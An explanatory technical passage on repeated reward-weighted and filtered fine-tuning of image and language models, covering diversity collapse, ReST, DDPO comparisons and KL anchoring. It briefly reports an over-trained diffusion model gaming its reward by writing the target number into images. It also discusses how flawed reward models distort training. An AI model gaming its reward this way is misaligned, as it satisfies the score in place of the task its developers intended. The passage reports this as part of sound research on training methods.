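When returns are used directly as weights, adding a constant to them changes how quickly the policy comes to favor the better action. Suppose two actions have returns of 1 and 0.9 and start out equally likely. The worse action becomes 100 times less likely than the better one after 44 rounds. If both returns are 10 higher, this takes 505 rounds, because the weights 10.9 and 11 are nearly equal. Exponential weights don't have this problem, since the constant cancels.

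Exponential weights favor actions with random rewards, and repeated rounds amplify this bias. In the counterexample from Štrupl and colleagues, one lever always pays 1, and the other pays 2 a third of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.67. With weights of 3^r, the safe lever has an average weight of 3 and the risky one 3.67. The probability of choosing the risky lever rises from 50% to 55% after one round and to 99% after 23.

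Two papers analyze repeated filtering of samples. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) treats repeated fine-tuning on answers with a binary reward as expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps. Each pass through both steps raises a lower bound on the log-probability of a high reward or leaves it unchanged. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that when models retrain on samples selected according to users' preferences, the expected reward rises and its variance goes to zero.

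The policy therefore loses diversity as it converges. In Štrupl and colleagues' proof, the limiting policy assigns all probability in each state to the actions with the highest value. This suits a robot that needs a single good movement, but usually not a model that writes text or draws pictures.

### Collapse in image models

Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this loss of diversity in image-generating flow-matching models, the counterpart of the flow policies used for robots, in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*. The reward weight again multiplies the training error. They prove that N perfectly fitted rounds multiply the original distribution by the Nth power of the weight, and that the result converges to a single image as N grows if one image has the highest reward.

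Fan and colleagues tested this on a model of handwritten digits. The reward was a classifier's probability that the digit is even minus its probability that the digit is odd. Raising the inverse temperature η, which they call τ although it multiplies the reward, made the digits less varied. At η = 10 without any restraint, the output collapsed, even though many different images of even digits should score close to the maximum of 1.

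Small differences in score can explain part of this. At η = 10, an image that the classifier scores 0.01 higher gains only 11% in weight per round, but a factor of 22,000 over 100 rounds. Variety can also disappear by chance. If a model simply memorized its training samples, two new samples would copy the same one with probability 1/ESS. With an ESS of 200, two samples after 100 rounds would have a 39% chance of tracing back to the same original, even if all rewards were equal. Real models generalize between samples, so they should lose variety more slowly.

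To prevent collapse, Fan and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the original model. It limits the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. They use this distance because the KL divergence takes a lot of computation for flow models. The penalty is α times the squared difference between the predictions of the original model and the model being trained. This squared difference bounds the distance up to a constant.

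They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a large image generator, with reward-based methods including RAFT and ReFT. The reward was the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The diversity score is the average distance between the CLIP representations of the generated images.

| Method | CLIP score | Diversity | CLIP score with penalty | Diversity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
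| Original model | 28.69 | 4.78 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Exponential weights | 33.63 | 3.47 | 35.46 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 2.05 | 30.88 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 3.26 | 32.03 | 3.63 |

Without the penalty, exponential weights reduced diversity by 27% and RAFT reduced it by 57%. For the prompt "a cat in the sky", all three methods produced nearly identical images. The penalty restored part of the diversity for every method.

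The penalty also raised every CLIP score, which the theory doesn't predict. A penalty can't raise the best reachable reward, so the unpenalized models must have fallen short of theirs, perhaps because they converged early on mediocre images. The evidence is limited because each score averages only 64 images and has no error bars. Some loss of diversity is harmless, since images that ignore the prompt vary more than images that follow it.

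In a separate experiment with small natural images, Fan and colleagues did find a tradeoff when they rewarded compressible images. Raising α from 0 to 1 lowered the final reward but kept the model closer to the original.

### Repeated weighting against policy gradients

Black and colleagues compared repeated reward weighting with their policy gradient method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), on Stable Diffusion v1.4. DDPO treats each step that removes noise from an image as an action with a known probability, and makes the steps that led to high rewards more likely. The rewards were small file size, large file size and a predicted aesthetic score.

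DDPO reached higher rewards than repeated weighting on all three tasks for the same number of scored images. Exponential weights with an inverse temperature of 0.2, normalized over the images for each prompt, did about as well as a filter that kept the top 10%.

That similarity is surprising because, if the rewards had unit variance, one ideal round of the exponential weights would raise the mean reward by 0.2σ and one round of the filter would raise it by 1.75σ. The sharpness of the weights was therefore probably not the main limit on either method. Black and colleagues offer another explanation, that the theory behind reward weighting holds only loosely because a diffusion model's training loss is only a bound on its log-likelihood.

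They also split a fixed number of samples into different numbers of rounds. More rounds helped up to a point and then hurt, and no split matched DDPO's final performance. Every round had 400 gradient updates of 128 images each, so rounds with fewer images reused each image more. Each image is used about 5 times with 10,000 images per round, but would be used about 51 times with 1,000. Overfitting within a round may explain part of the decline, along with accumulated errors.

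In another experiment, an error built up from round to round. When Stable Diffusion generates an image, it combines a prediction that uses the prompt with one that ignores it. Training only the prediction that uses the prompt made no difference in the first round, but performance deteriorated rapidly in later ones. Black and colleagues suspect that the combined prediction became miscalibrated and produced worse images, which the next round then trained on. Training the combined prediction solved the problem.

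*Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) weights the ordinary pretraining loss by advantages and reports convergence up to 34 times faster than Flow-GRPO, a policy gradient method, on two large image models. It also shows that DDPO implicitly trains on noisy targets, which increases variance. Its weights follow from a policy gradient, so the result doesn't show that the 2023 exponential weights would do better with other settings.

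### Raising the threshold in steps: ReST

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) applied filtered imitation repeatedly to machine translation. ReST alternates between Grow and Improve steps. In a Grow step, the model generates several translations of each source sentence, and a reward model scores them. In an Improve step, the model trains on the translations that score above a threshold.

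If a model fits the filtered samples perfectly, filtering a second time at the same threshold has no effect, because every new sample already passes. ReST therefore raises the threshold over several Improve steps, using values from 0.7 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the Improve steps after one Grow step use the same translations, so ReST doesn't need to generate new ones for each step.

In theory, only the last threshold matters for a fixed set of translations. In practice, the earlier steps help because fewer translations pass as the threshold rises, and language models quickly overfit small datasets. Gulcehre and colleagues start each step from the previous step's model and lower the learning rate.

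The table shows the average reward on German-to-English translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Average reward | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 70.9 | 16 million |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 | 16 million |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 | 32 million |
| PPO | 71.6 | 24 million |

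The second Grow step added 5.3 points here, but only 0.8 on an internal English-to-Chinese dataset. Human raters also preferred ReST's translations to those of the supervised model, so the gains extended beyond the reward model's scores.

ReST keeps the original dataset in the training mixture so that the model doesn't drift too far. Gulcehre and colleagues did not measure diversity directly in these experiments, but the models' translations had not all become the same, because generating several and keeping the best one still improved the results. The best ReST model needed fewer than 10 candidates to match the supervised model with 200.

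More recent evidence on diversity is mixed. RAFT++ lost much more entropy than GRPO in the comparison by Xiong and colleagues. *ReST-RL* (2025), which combines a ReST-style cycle with GRPO, found no similar loss of diversity. After training, the model's Self-BLEU score, which is higher when outputs share more wording, was close to the original model's and lower than with ordinary GRPO. However, this method trains with GRPO's loss, so the result doesn't show that repeated filtered imitation would preserve diversity.

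### Anchoring to the original model

A KL penalty toward the original model π₀ gives the rounds a fixed end point. The model that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from π₀ is proportional to π₀ exp(r/β), which is also the target of a single weighted round at temperature β.

Repeated rounds can approach this target gradually. In each round, the program samples from the current model π_k and uses the weight

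w = exp((r − β log(π_k/π₀))/T),

where T is the temperature of the round and π_k/π₀ is the ratio of the answer's probabilities under the two models.

If the model after k rounds is proportional to π₀ exp(cr), the log-ratio equals cr plus a constant for each prompt. The next round then changes c to

c + (1 − βc)/T.

The change is zero when c = 1/β, so training stops at π₀ exp(r/β). If T is at least β, c approaches 1/β steadily, and T affects only the number of rounds needed. The table compares anchored and unanchored rounds at T = 2σ, using Gaussian rewards and β = 0.5σ for the anchored rounds.

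| Rounds completed | Gain without anchor | Gain with anchor | ESS fraction in the latest anchored round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5σ | 0.50σ | 78% |
| 2 | 1σ | 0.88σ | 87% |
| 6 | 3σ | 1.64σ | 98.6% |
| 10 | 5σ | 1.89σ | 99.9% |
| 20 | 10σ | 1.99σ | nearly 100% |

The anchored model never gains more than 2σ or moves more than 2 nats from the original. Its ESS rises because the weights become equal as it approaches the end point. Letting β go to zero removes the anchor and restores the greedy limit. The regularized policy gradient in *Diffusion Controller* (2026) likewise becomes the ordinary one used in DDPO when the temperature is zero.

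In the ideal case, stopping early has the same effect as anchoring: six unanchored rounds at ησ = 0.5 give exactly the anchored model with β = σ/3. This agrees with work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which Black and colleagues cite as suggesting that KL penalties may in practice be equivalent to early stopping. Black and colleagues picked by hand the last checkpoint before each model deteriorated. When they trained DDPO for too long, the model rewarded for large files produced pure noise, and the model rewarded for showing the right number of animals learned to write something like the number into the picture.

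An anchor also limits how much a flawed reward can distort the model. If a reward model always overrates one kind of answer by 0.5σ, six rounds without an anchor at ησ = 0.5 make such answers 4.5 times too common relative to others, and the factor grows with each further round. With an anchor at β = 0.5σ, the factor never exceeds e ≈ 2.7.

Mixing original data into every round is another way to anchor training, but it leads to a different limit. Suppose 10% of the original answers are correct, and each round trains on 20% original data and 80% new samples weighted at η = 1. The share of correct answers then settles at about 72%, whereas without the original data it would approach 100%. This value depends on both the mixing share and η, so changing the temperature changes both the final model and how quickly training reaches it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated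 Data* (2025) summarizes earlier results showing that mixing in real data keeps the model from drifting far from the data distribution, while the expected value of exp(r) still rises above its level in the data.

The KL anchor requires the original model's probability for every new sample, so the program has to keep a frozen copy of that model and run it on each one. The log-ratio can also add noise. In the ideal calculation it depends only on the reward, but a real model also changes in ways unrelated to the reward. Over a long answer, these changes can add up to many nats, which makes the weights less even and lowers the ESS. A higher T reduces this effect but requires more rounds.
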